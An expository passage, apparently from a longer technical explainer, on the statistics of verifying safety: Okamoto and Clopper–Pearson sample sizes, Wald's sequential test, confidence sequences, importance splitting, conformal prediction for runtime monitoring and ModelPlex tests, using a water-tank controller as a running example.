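For the tank, the specification could be that the level stays within bounds for one simulated day. Each day is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "fail" with an unknown probability p.

### A sample size that ignores the size of the system

Suppose a fraction p̂ of n independent runs fail. An inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959 limits the probability that this fraction is too high by ε or more:

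P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The same limit applies to a fraction that is too low by ε or more, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most twice as large. To keep it at or below δ, the engineer needs

2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. Dividing by 0.0002 and rounding up gives 18,445 runs.

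The formula has no term for the number of states. One model that Jegourel and colleagues simulated has about 2.3 × 10¹⁴⁴ states, and 18,445 runs would be enough for it too, although each run may take longer than a run of the tank. Shield synthesis, by contrast, needs a game with about 130 billion states for only four tanks. Sampling avoids this growth because it estimates only the overall share of failing runs and does not work out which states are dangerous.

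Increasing precision takes far more runs than increasing confidence. Halving the error to 0.005 quadruples the number of runs, but raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent only about doubles it, to 38,005. An error of 0.01 is much too large for estimating small risks. If none of the 18,445 runs fails, an engineer can conclude from the formula only that p is below 1 per cent, which is not enough if the risk limit is 1 in 1,000.

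### Which intervals keep their stated confidence

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a method sound if, for every possible true probability p, its interval contains p at least as often as the confidence level states. Coverage that is sufficient only on average over all values of p does not qualify, because a given system has only one p and the engineer does not know it. The table compares common methods.

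| Method | Sound? | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto bound | yes | 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | yes | at most 9,701 runs for the same result |
| Blyth–Still–Casella and Wang intervals | yes | very short intervals, but expensive to compute |
| Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals | no | too many wrong results for some values of p |
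| Wilson interval with continuity correction | no | falls slightly short at high confidence if p is near 0 or 1 |
| Chow–Robbins procedure, which recomputes a Wald interval after each run and stops once it is narrow enough | no | reaches the stated confidence only in the limit of ever narrower intervals |

The Wald interval is the one in most textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for 95 per cent confidence. If no run fails, p̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. If the true p is 1 in 1,000, about 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 runs contain no failure, so the interval misses the true value at least that often. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every value of p that would not make the observed number of failures surprisingly high or low. For 1,000 runs without a failure, it extends from 0 to 0.37 per cent. Budde and colleagues recommend it for estimating probabilities.

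They also surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Five of eight tools used a sound method when the user fixes the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the tool decides how many runs to make.

Averages, such as the mean number of litres spilled per day, are harder to estimate than probabilities because a rare run can contribute a huge amount. Budde and colleagues built a model in which such rare runs determine the average. With 500 runs, a standard 95 per cent interval contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time. On 44 more realistic problems, the standard interval fell significantly short of 95 per cent in 10 cases. The Chow–Robbins procedure fell short in 16, and in the worst case its intervals contained the true average only 72 per cent of the time. Sound methods exist if the engineer knows an upper limit on what one run can contribute, but none works for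 every unbounded quantity.

### Wald's sequential test

An engineer often needs to know only whether a risk is acceptable, and the answer may be clear after a few runs. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced a test that can stop after any run. Statistical model checkers have traditionally relied on this test, according to *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026).

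The engineer chooses two failure probabilities, p₀ and a larger p₁. The test should accept the system if p is at most p₀ and reject it if p is at least p₁. The range between them is the indifference region, where either answer will do. The engineer also chooses α, the tolerated probability of rejecting a good system, and β, the tolerated probability of accepting a bad one. The test keeps a running total that starts at 0:

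```
after a failed run:       add ln(p₁ / p₀)
after a successful run:   add ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)), which is negative
reject and stop if        total ≥ ln((1 − β) / α)
accept and stop if        total ≤ ln(β / (1 − α))
```

The total is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the results so far under p₁ to their probability under p₀. If p₀ = 1 per cent, p₁ = 3 per cent and α = β = 5 per cent, each failure adds 1.099, each success subtracts 0.0204, and the test stops when the total reaches 2.944 or −2.944. In the following example, only run 60 fails.

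| Run | Result | Total after the run | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | success | −1.204 | continue |
| 60 | failure | −0.106 | continue |
| 100 | success | −0.922 | continue |
| 199 | success | −2.942 | continue |
| 200 | success | −2.963 | accept |

Without the failure, the test would have accepted the tank after 145 runs. It would have rejected the tank after three failures in the first 20 runs. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs more than 500 runs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average than the sequential test when p equals p₀ or p₁. If p lies between them, the sequential test can take longer, and it has no fixed maximum length. The saving matters when runs are expensive, which is why *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test for repeated trials of AI agents.

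Acceptance in the example is evidence that p is below 3 per cent, not that it is below 1 per cent. The stopping limits are also approximations, so one of the two error rates can slightly exceed its chosen value. Legay and Delahaye give an example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, where the error rates are guaranteed only to be at most 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, they were lower, at 0.175 and 0.082.

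### Stopping at any time

Wald's test allows for repeated looks at the data, but an ordinary confidence interval does not. Someone who computes a 95 per cent interval after 100 runs and another after 200 has two chances to be wrong. If they keep adding runs until the interval looks good, the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, state the difference exactly. Write Iₙ for the interval after n runs. An ordinary interval guarantees that

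P(p ∈ Iₙ) ≥ 1 − δ for each n chosen in advance,

while a confidence sequence guarantees that

P(p ∈ Iₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

They prove that the usual intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, can fail the stricter condition completely. For any small enough δ, there is a value of p for which the second probability is zero, so anyone who keeps checking is certain to see the interval miss p at some point.

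One way to build a confidence sequence is to test every candidate value q of the failure probability at once. Before each run, the program uses the earlier runs to forecast the probability of failure. After the run, it divides the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result by the probability under q, and multiplies these ratios over all runs. If q is the true value, the product has an average of 1 after any number of runs, and Ville's inequality implies that it has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For 95 per cent confidence, the program discards q when its product reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form the interval. The product is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. Anyone may check it at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

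Kueffner and colleagues apply confidence sequences to Markov decision processes with many unknown transition probabilities, which a program estimates while repeatedly checking whether it has enough data. Their tool needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best methods. They also found that most earlier methods reused the full error allowance at each check, which invalidates those methods' correctness proofs.

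### When no run fails

Safety requirements often set limits so low that a test should not produce any failures. If p is the failure probability, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p at 95 per cent confidence, the engineer needs enough runs to bring this down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Bound on p | Runs needed, all successful | Time at one second per run |
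|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

These numbers apply only if the engineer fixes n in advance and no run fails. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p runs. Restarting the count after each failure is invalid, because even a system that fails once in 100 runs will eventually succeed 2,995 times in a row. A confidence sequence lets the engineer stop at any time but needs more runs. With a uniform prior on p, it takes about 12,400 runs without a failure to show that p is below 1 in 1,000.

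Slow runs make even modest bounds impractical. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), one agent in a simulated population used a language model to make its decisions. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At that speed, 2,995 runs would take more than 15 days. The study needed only 20 because it accepted an interval 0.1 wide. Its tool, MultiVeStA, decides when to stop by default with the Chow–Robbins procedure, which Budde and colleagues class as unsound.

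### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used similar arithmetic to argue that no feasible amount of testing can confirm the reliability that aircraft and nuclear plants require. Their example is a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Software exactly at that limit runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, which would take 1,141,550 years on one test unit or 114 years on 10,000. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten units. By the 3/p rule, 95 per cent confidence requires about three times as many hours, all without a failure.

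They then considered three ways around the problem. One is to find and fix bugs, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

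Another way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight controller processes ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to skip, and checking whether each output is correct also takes time.

The last is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, the system then has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far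 more shared failures than independence would produce. Confirming independence at the required level would take as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. Multiplying the failure probability of a tested controller by that of a proved monitor raises the same difficulty.

Butler and Finelli claim only that tests cannot measure whether such software is reliable enough, not that it is unreliable. Their numbers are for the real program running at its normal speed. A simulator that finishes a run in ten microseconds can complete three billion runs in about eight hours, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator, and someone has to show that the real system fails no more often. Runs collected during deployment avoid this problem, but a failure in one can hurt people.

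### Splitting a rare event into steps

If a simulator is available, there are faster ways to estimate a small probability than plain repetition. Importance splitting divides the path to the rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose that 1 in 100 simulated tanks reaches 90 litres, 1 in 100 of those goes on to reach 96, and 1 in 100 of those overflows. The probability of an overflow is then 1 in a million. The program estimates it as follows:

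1. It starts 10,000 runs and saves the complete state of each run that reaches 90 litres.
2. It starts 10,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states and saves those that reach 96.
3. It does the same from 96 litres and counts the overflows.
4. It multiplies the three success rates.

About 100 runs succeed at each stage, so these 30,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as 34 million ordinary ones. Jegourel and colleagues used the method to estimate probabilities near 1 in a million on three models. The method took 7.3 seconds on a model of computers electing a leader, which has about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ states. They estimated that plain simulation would have needed 30 hours for the same precision.

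The method needs an importance function, which scores how close each state is to the rare event. For the tank, the water level is an obvious choice. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) notes that finding a good function is difficult in general. With a poor choice, no run may reach the next stage. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) says that programs can now derive effective functions automatically for many applications. This can still be hard, as in the paper's example of a system that fails only if its backup power and mains supply fail in a particular order. The score then has to account for when each component will fail, not just whether it is working now.

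The statistical guarantee is also weaker than for simple coin tosses. Jegourel and colleagues' interval relies on a normal approximation, and Budde and colleagues leave sound intervals for rare-event methods to future work. Importance sampling instead makes the rare event more frequent in the simulator and corrects for this with weights, but Jegourel and colleagues warn that its errors are hard to bound.

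Both techniques require control over a simulator, since nobody can save the state of a real building and restart it 10,000 times. They also find only failures that the simulator can produce. If real tanks overflow mostly because level sensors stick, and the simulated sensor never sticks, splitting will give a precise estimate that leaves out the main cause of overflows. Calculating the probability from the whole model has the same limitation. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that this exhaustive approach works well for rare events but can be impractical when the model has too many states.

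### What the runs must be like

All the sample sizes above assume that the runs are independent and occur with the same probabilities as in operation. Simulating one summer day 18,445 times with the same pattern of demand gives only one independent run. The monitor must also classify the runs correctly. If it misses half the failures, the estimate will converge to half the true failure probability, and more runs will make the engineer more confident in that wrong estimate.

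Each run must also end with a verdict, so the requirement usually needs a deadline. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem of having no deadline with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and no finite series of tails is enough to tell which. A method that draws conclusions about unlimited time therefore needs the same extra knowledge of the possible transitions as a robust shield does.

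The tank's original environment model also lacks probabilities for the flows, so a simulator cannot draw random runs from it until someone adds them. The choice can matter more than the number of runs. Take the faulty controller that opens the valve at 94.5 litres, and suppose that every inflow between 1 and 2 litres and every outflow between 0 and 1 is equally likely:

| How the simulator picks the flows | Probability of overflow in the three compulsory seconds |
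|---|---|
| new random flows each second | 1 in 46,080 |
| random flows that stay the same for all three seconds | 1 in 72 |
| the worst flows within the ranges | certain |

All three simulators stay within the original model's ranges, and a statistical model checker would confirm the figure for whichever simulator it was given.

Legay and Delahaye warn that the basic method does not work for models that mix random events with choices that have no probabilities. Budde and colleagues made all such choices uniformly at random in their experiments, which is enough to compare statistical methods but does not measure the worst case. Kueffner and colleagues' method can look for the worst case by estimating the highest probability of reaching a set of failure states under any way of making the choices. To do so, it must be able to try out the choices itself and restart the system as often as needed.

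## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system fails over all its runs, but an operator usually wants to know about the run in progress. A tank that overflows on one day in 1,000 may still overflow today. A program can predict the tank's water level ten seconds from now, but the prediction may be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, gives the prediction a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

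### The algorithm and its proof

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which needs two separate sets of past cases. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give these steps:

1. Fit a predictor to the first set.
2. Use it to predict the n cases in the second set, the calibration data, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure rate of α, the margin is the error in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
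4. For a new case, the region extends from the prediction minus the margin to the prediction plus the margin.

Suppose an engineer picks one random moment on each of 99 days, has the program predict the tank's level ten seconds ahead, and records the error. For 90 per cent coverage, α is 0.1 and k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 litres and the program now predicts 93 litres, the region is 91.2 to 94.8 litres.

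The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data, old and new together, carries no information. If no two of the 100 errors (the 99 old ones and the new one) are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the margin exactly when at most 89 of the old errors are smaller, so that its rank is 90 or lower. This has probability 90/100. In general the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase the coverage.

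The proof doesn't depend on how good the predictor is. A program that always predicts 50 litres would also reach 90 per cent coverage, but with a very wide margin. Step 2 can also use a score other than the size of the error, such as a language model's rating of how risky an AI agent's action is.

Independent cases from the same distribution are exchangeable, but the cases in many real datasets are not. Errors in consecutive seconds of one day tend to be similar, which is why the engineer takes one moment per day. A slowly drifting level sensor breaks exchangeability because later errors are larger than earlier ones. The calibration data must also be separate from the data used to fit the predictor, because a predictor's errors on the cases it learned from are usually smaller than its errors on new cases. For a similar reason, the guarantee no longer holds if the engineer compares two predictors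 on the calibration data and keeps the better one.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, describe the method as a test of exchangeability. For each possible outcome, the test checks whether the new case would stand out from the old ones if that outcome occurred, and the prediction region contains every outcome that passes. They also give a short proof of the known result that any method guaranteeing coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction.

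### What the 90 per cent averages over

The 90 per cent is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. If many engineers each collected their own 99 errors and made one prediction, about 90 per cent of their regions would contain the true level. But an engineer who collects 99 errors once and uses the same margin for years may have drawn an unlucky sample that makes the margin too small, and then fewer than 90 per cent of the later regions would be expected to contain the true level.

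For independent errors without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of the coverage once the calibration data is fixed. If (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number,

coverage ~ Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)), with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

With 99 errors, the standard deviation of the true coverage is √(0.09/101), or about 3 percentage points. The engineer has a 46 per cent chance of getting a margin whose true coverage is below 90 per cent, and a 6 per cent chance of one below 85 per cent.

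| Calibration errors | Margin for 90 per cent coverage | Standard deviation of the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | the largest error | 9 points |
| 99 | the 90th smallest | 3 points |
| 999 | the 900th smallest | 0.9 points |
| 9,999 | the 9,000th smallest | 0.3 points |

An engineer who wants a guarantee for one particular margin can choose a larger one. If the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, the chance that its coverage is below 90 per cent falls to 2.5 per cent. This guarantee has both a bound on the failure rate and a confidence level, like those of statistical model checking. It requires the errors to be independent, not just exchangeable.

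The margin is finite only if k is at most n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For 90 per cent coverage, conformal prediction needs at least nine calibration errors. With only eight, the region has to include every possible level. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 errors, and 1 in a million requires 999,999. These numbers are about a third of the 3/p failure-free runs that statistical model checking needs for a failure rate of p, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With 999 errors and the largest as the margin, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 2,995 errors, which is also the number of failure-free runs that statistical model checking needs for that bound.

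### Why no method can cover every individual case

Marginal coverage is an average over all cases, so it can be high even when the regions are nearly always wrong for one group of cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could have 95 per cent coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients.

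Suppose that one in ten of the tank predictions falls in the morning rush, when the level changes quickly. All of those predictions could be wrong and the overall coverage could still be 90 per cent. Dangerous situations are usually rare, so a safety monitor can have good marginal coverage and still fail in those situations.

Conditional coverage would guarantee 90 per cent coverage in each situation separately. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can do this without further assumptions. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, if a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length in almost every situation that has zero probability of occurring exactly. When situations vary continuously, as water levels and temperatures do, that includes almost all situations. The method is then no more informative than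 one that ignores the data and answers "any value" 90 per cent of the time and "no value" the other 10 per cent.

The idea behind the proof is that a finite sample can't rule out strange behaviour in a situation it doesn't contain. Take one exact situation x and any outcome y, however absurd. Angelopoulos and colleagues compare the real tank with an imaginary one that behaves the same way, except that with a tiny probability ε it is put in situation x and the outcome is y. The proof then has three steps:

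1. In the imaginary tank, situation x has a positive probability and always leads to y. To have 90 per cent coverage there, the region for x must contain y at least 90 per cent of the time.
2. A sample of n cases from the imaginary tank contains the strange case with a probability of at most nε. Otherwise it looks just like a sample from the real tank, so for the real tank the region must contain y with a probability of at least 0.9 − nε.
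3. Since ε can be as small as one likes, that probability must be at least 0.9. The argument works for every y, so the region for x must contain each possible outcome at least 90 per cent of the time.

The method therefore has to give useless regions even for a tank that behaves perfectly smoothly.

Tibshirani and colleagues reach the same conclusion through hypothesis testing. A small region corresponds to a test that rejects most wrong outcomes. Conditional coverage requires the test to be valid for every distribution of outcomes in situation x, including one where all outcomes are equally likely. The probability that the test rejects an outcome chosen uniformly at random is therefore at most α. For a tank that holds between 0 and 100 litres, regions with 90 per cent conditional coverage must be at least 90 litres wide on average.

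Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance. The engineer can calibrate separately for the morning rush and for the rest of the day, which gives each group its own 90 per cent guarantee. But each group needs at least nine errors of its own for a finite margin, and many more for a reliable one.

Covering every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, without listing the groups in advance, requires much wider ranges. Barber and colleagues proved that doing this with a failure rate of α in each group is essentially no easier than achieving marginal coverage with a failure rate of αδ. For 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, the doctor would need ranges about as wide as those for 99.5 per cent marginal coverage.

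### Predicting violations

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal prediction to warn of violations before they happen. The specifications are in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for time-limited requirements on measured quantities. STL gives each trace a robustness, a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. If the level must stay below 100 litres for the next ten seconds, the robustness is 100 minus the highest level in that time. The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the robustness values of A and B, and that of "A or B" is the larger.

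In their direct method, a program predicts the rest of each calibration run and calculates the robustness of the predicted trace. The score is the predicted robustness minus the true one, so it is large when the prediction was too optimistic. The margin C is the score in position k, as before. During operation, with a probability of at least 1 − α,

true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C.

Suppose C is 1.8 litres. If the program predicts a peak of 95 litres, the lower bound on robustness is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2, and the monitor reports that the tank is safe. If it predicts a peak of 99 litres, the bound is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the monitor gives a warning. An ordinary monitor would output "undecided" in both cases.

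Lindemann and colleagues point out that these probabilities are not conditional on what the monitor has observed. The guarantee limits the share of all runs in which the monitor reports "safe" and a violation follows. If α is 10 per cent and the monitor reports "safe" in only half of the runs, up to 20 per cent of those reports could be wrong.

The indirect method puts a region around the predicted state at each future time and calculates the worst robustness within those regions. This lets an operator see which part of a specification is in danger, which the direct method doesn't show. The original version split α over the time steps. With ten steps and an overall failure rate of 10 per cent, each step could fail only 1 per cent of the time, which requires at least 99 calibration runs instead of nine. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao,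 Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids the split by scaling the errors at each step to a comparable size and using the largest one in the run as the score. One margin then covers all steps together, but the indirect method is still more conservative than the direct one.

A guarantee about a single moment may also be weaker than it looks for a monitor that runs all day. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bounds that hold throughout an episode from bounds that hold at one random time within it. If the tank's bounds had 90 per cent coverage at a random second, they could be wrong for 8,640 seconds every day, whereas 90 per cent coverage of whole days would mean they were right at every second on at least 90 per cent of days, on average.

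Hoxha and colleagues' monitor estimates distances and speeds from camera images, and a single calibration covers many specifications. The monitor computes lower bounds on the robustness of a fixed list of simple requirements, such as keeping a safe distance for the last K steps. If all those bounds hold, the monitor can bound any combination of the requirements by taking the smallest bound where they are joined by "and" and the largest where they are joined by "or". In a simulation of a pedestrian crossing, this approach gave bounds up to four times tighter over long periods than a simpler version that estimated only the current distances and speeds and combined those estimates over time. The simpler version was better over short periods. On real driving data from the self-driving car company Waymo, both reached the promised coverage.

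In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a component to a finished controller that warns of failures a set time in advance. They prove that the rate of failures without a timely warning stays below a chosen limit if the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. A component that always warned would also meet this limit, so they train theirs to keep false alarms rare. In small environments where they could calculate the lowest possible false-alarm rate, their component came close to it. They also tested it on simulated walking robots and quadcopters. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of missed failures rose fairly gradually.

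### When conditions change

Engineers often calibrate a monitor on data from a simulator or a single season and then use it under different conditions. The ordinary guarantee no longer applies after such a distribution shift. Engineers can run statistical tests for a shift during operation, and they can also design the monitor in advance to allow for one.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the engineer knows an upper bound ε on the size of the shift. One way to measure the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If no event's probability changes by more than ε, a margin that fails with probability α − ε under the old conditions fails with a probability of at most α under the new ones. The engineer therefore calibrates for a failure rate of α − ε instead of α. For the tank with 99 errors and a target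 of 90 per cent, the margin changes as follows:

| Assumed bound on the shift | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | the 90th smallest error |
| 0.05 | the 95th smallest |
| 0.09 | the largest |
| 0.1 or more | infinite |

A strict failure rate therefore allows almost no shift. If α is 1 in 1,000, no event's probability may change by more than 0.001, however much calibration data there is.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated altitude data for an F-16. They made 2,000 calibration runs by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to one simulated flight, then tested the method on runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 feet. They aimed for 80 per cent coverage and estimated the shift at 0.142. Correcting for this shift moved the margin from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th, which would nearly double it if the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero. Of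 the two direct methods, only the robust one reached 80 per cent. The indirect methods reached it even without the correction because they were already conservative enough.

In Zhao and colleagues' second simulation, a robot arm had to carry a box to a target and show it to a human inspector on the way, without moving it too fast near the inspector. Between calibration and testing, only the range of the box's starting positions changed, moving by one centimetre in two directions. For the direct method, they estimated the resulting distribution shift at 0.051. They could still calculate a finite margin because they aimed for 80 per cent coverage; with a target of 95 per cent, the margin would have been infinite.

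Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift for the robot arm from 800 runs in each set of conditions, but only to validate the method. An engineer with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly, without bounding the shift. The robust method is therefore most useful when such data is scarce, and then the bound is hard to check. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers can treat ε as a tuning parameter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to drone swarms, where one drone that deliberately departs from the plan can cause a shift. They too note that ε is often not exactly known. If the engineer guesses ε, the coverage guarantee depends on that guess.

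Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If the tank's calibration days were mostly in summer and winter is coming, errors from cold days should count for more. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights from a small amount of data from the new conditions. Weighting can produce a smaller margin than guarding against every possible shift, but it corrects only for changes in how often each kind of case occurs. It won't help if the water level now responds differently to the same valve setting, for instance because of a leak.

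### When the controller acts on the prediction

A monitor that only watches the tank doesn't affect what happens next. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), however, a negative lower bound on robustness triggers a safety override, so the prediction influences the outcome. This can break exchangeability even if nothing else about the system has changed.

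Suppose the tank's old controller kept the level between 20 and 80 litres, and the calibration runs gave a margin of 1.8 litres. A new controller uses this margin and lets the level rise to 98 litres, because 98 + 1.8 is still below 100. But the calibration runs never went above 80 litres, and the predictor may be much less accurate there. F-16 pilots who come to rely on Auto GCAS could cause the same problem.

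Choosing between actions adds another problem. Suppose a controller predicts the outcomes of ten actions and takes the one with the best lower bound. If each bound independently has a 10 per cent chance of being too optimistic, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them is. A bound that is too optimistic makes its action look better than it is, so the controller picks such actions more often than it would by choosing at random.

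Recalibrating on the new runs doesn't fully solve the problem. When an override closes the valve in time, the level ends up lower than predicted and the prediction looks too pessimistic. Recalibrating on these runs reduces the margin, so the next version of the controller overrides later, which changes the data again. Engineers can break this cycle by keeping the controller and its margin unchanged, then estimating the failure rate of the whole system from fresh runs, as in statistical model checking.

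*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) describes a method that does not need exchangeability. At each step, the controller adjusts how cautious it is based on the losses so far. This limits the average loss for any sequence of events, including sequences influenced by the controller's own actions. But the controller can respond to a loss only after it has happened. A limit on the average is suitable for small losses, such as coming slightly too close to another vehicle, but not for a crash.

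This guarantee also requires that a sufficiently cautious decision exists. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) explicitly assumes that some setting will bring the loss down within a limited time. A tank at 98 litres with two compulsory seconds of inflow left has no such setting, because the valve will stay open for those two seconds at any setting.

Greater caution can also leave a controller with no action it is allowed to take. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), an agent can't observe its state exactly, so conformal prediction gives it a set of possible states, and a shield looks for an action that is safe in all of them. Higher coverage made the agent less likely to reach a failure state, but it also made the sets larger, so the shield more often found no safe action and the agent got stuck. Longer missions succeeded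 less often because every extra step was another chance to fail or get stuck.

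## Can the assumptions themselves be monitored?

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions that can fail during operation. The tank's shield needs the flows to stay within the model's ranges, and a conformal region needs exchangeable errors. One remedy is to monitor those assumptions too, and to switch to a backup when one of them fails. The system would then either be safe or raise an alarm in time for a response.

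### A test derived from the proof

Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a proof about a model of a bouncing ball does not make a car safer, even if the file is renamed "car". Even with a proper model of a car, an engineer still has to show that it fits the real one. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a program that takes a verified model and derives a test of whether a real run fits it. As long as the test passes, the proof applies to that run.

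Their main example is also a water tank, with a controller that sets the net flow f directly. Let x be the last reading of the level, x⁺ the new one, t the time between them, ε the longest time allowed between readings, and m the maximum level. The program derives this test:

```
−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε
x⁺ = x + f · t
0 ≤ t ≤ ε,   x ≥ 0,   x⁺ ≥ 0
```

The first line checks the controller's choice, the second checks the physics, and the third checks the timing and that the level is never negative. The program derives these checks from the condition that some run of the model leads from one reading to the next. A theorem prover simplifies that condition in advance, for instance by solving the equation for the water level, which leaves a few comparisons that depend on the actual readings. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of rules for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof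 at runtime.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the latest state is safe if the run started in a state that the proof covers and every pair of consecutive readings has passed the test. Each passing pair is a step the model allows, so the whole run is one of the model's runs, and the proof covers all of those. Checking the safety requirement directly would be simpler, but the alarm would come too late.

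The test can also expose a bad model. In Platzer's model, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so every real ball fails the resulting test. Sensor errors and small disturbances would also make an exact test fail often, so Mitsch and Platzer widen the model to include the deviations they expect.

### An inflow of 2.5 litres a second

For the tank used in earlier sections, with one reading a second, the physical part of the test is:

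```
valve open:     x ≤ x⁺ ≤ x + 2
valve closed:   x − 1 ≤ x⁺ ≤ x
```

Suppose the pressure in the mains rises and 2.5 litres a second flow in through the open valve. If nobody draws water, the level goes from 60 to 62.5 litres in a second and the test fails. If people draw at least half a litre a second, the level rises by 2 litres or less and the test passes, even though the assumption about the inflow is false. The false assumption does no harm yet, because the proof uses only the change in level. The test fails at the first reading that shows a rise of more than 2 litres.

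Whether that is soon enough depends on the level. The simple controller has room to spare, because it closes the valve at the first reading above 90 litres, which could now be as high as 92.5. The shield, however, allows the valve to open at 93 litres. With no demand, the next three readings are 95.5, 98 and 100.5. The test fails at 95.5, but the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, so the tank overflows unless the backup breaks the wear rule by closing the valve early.

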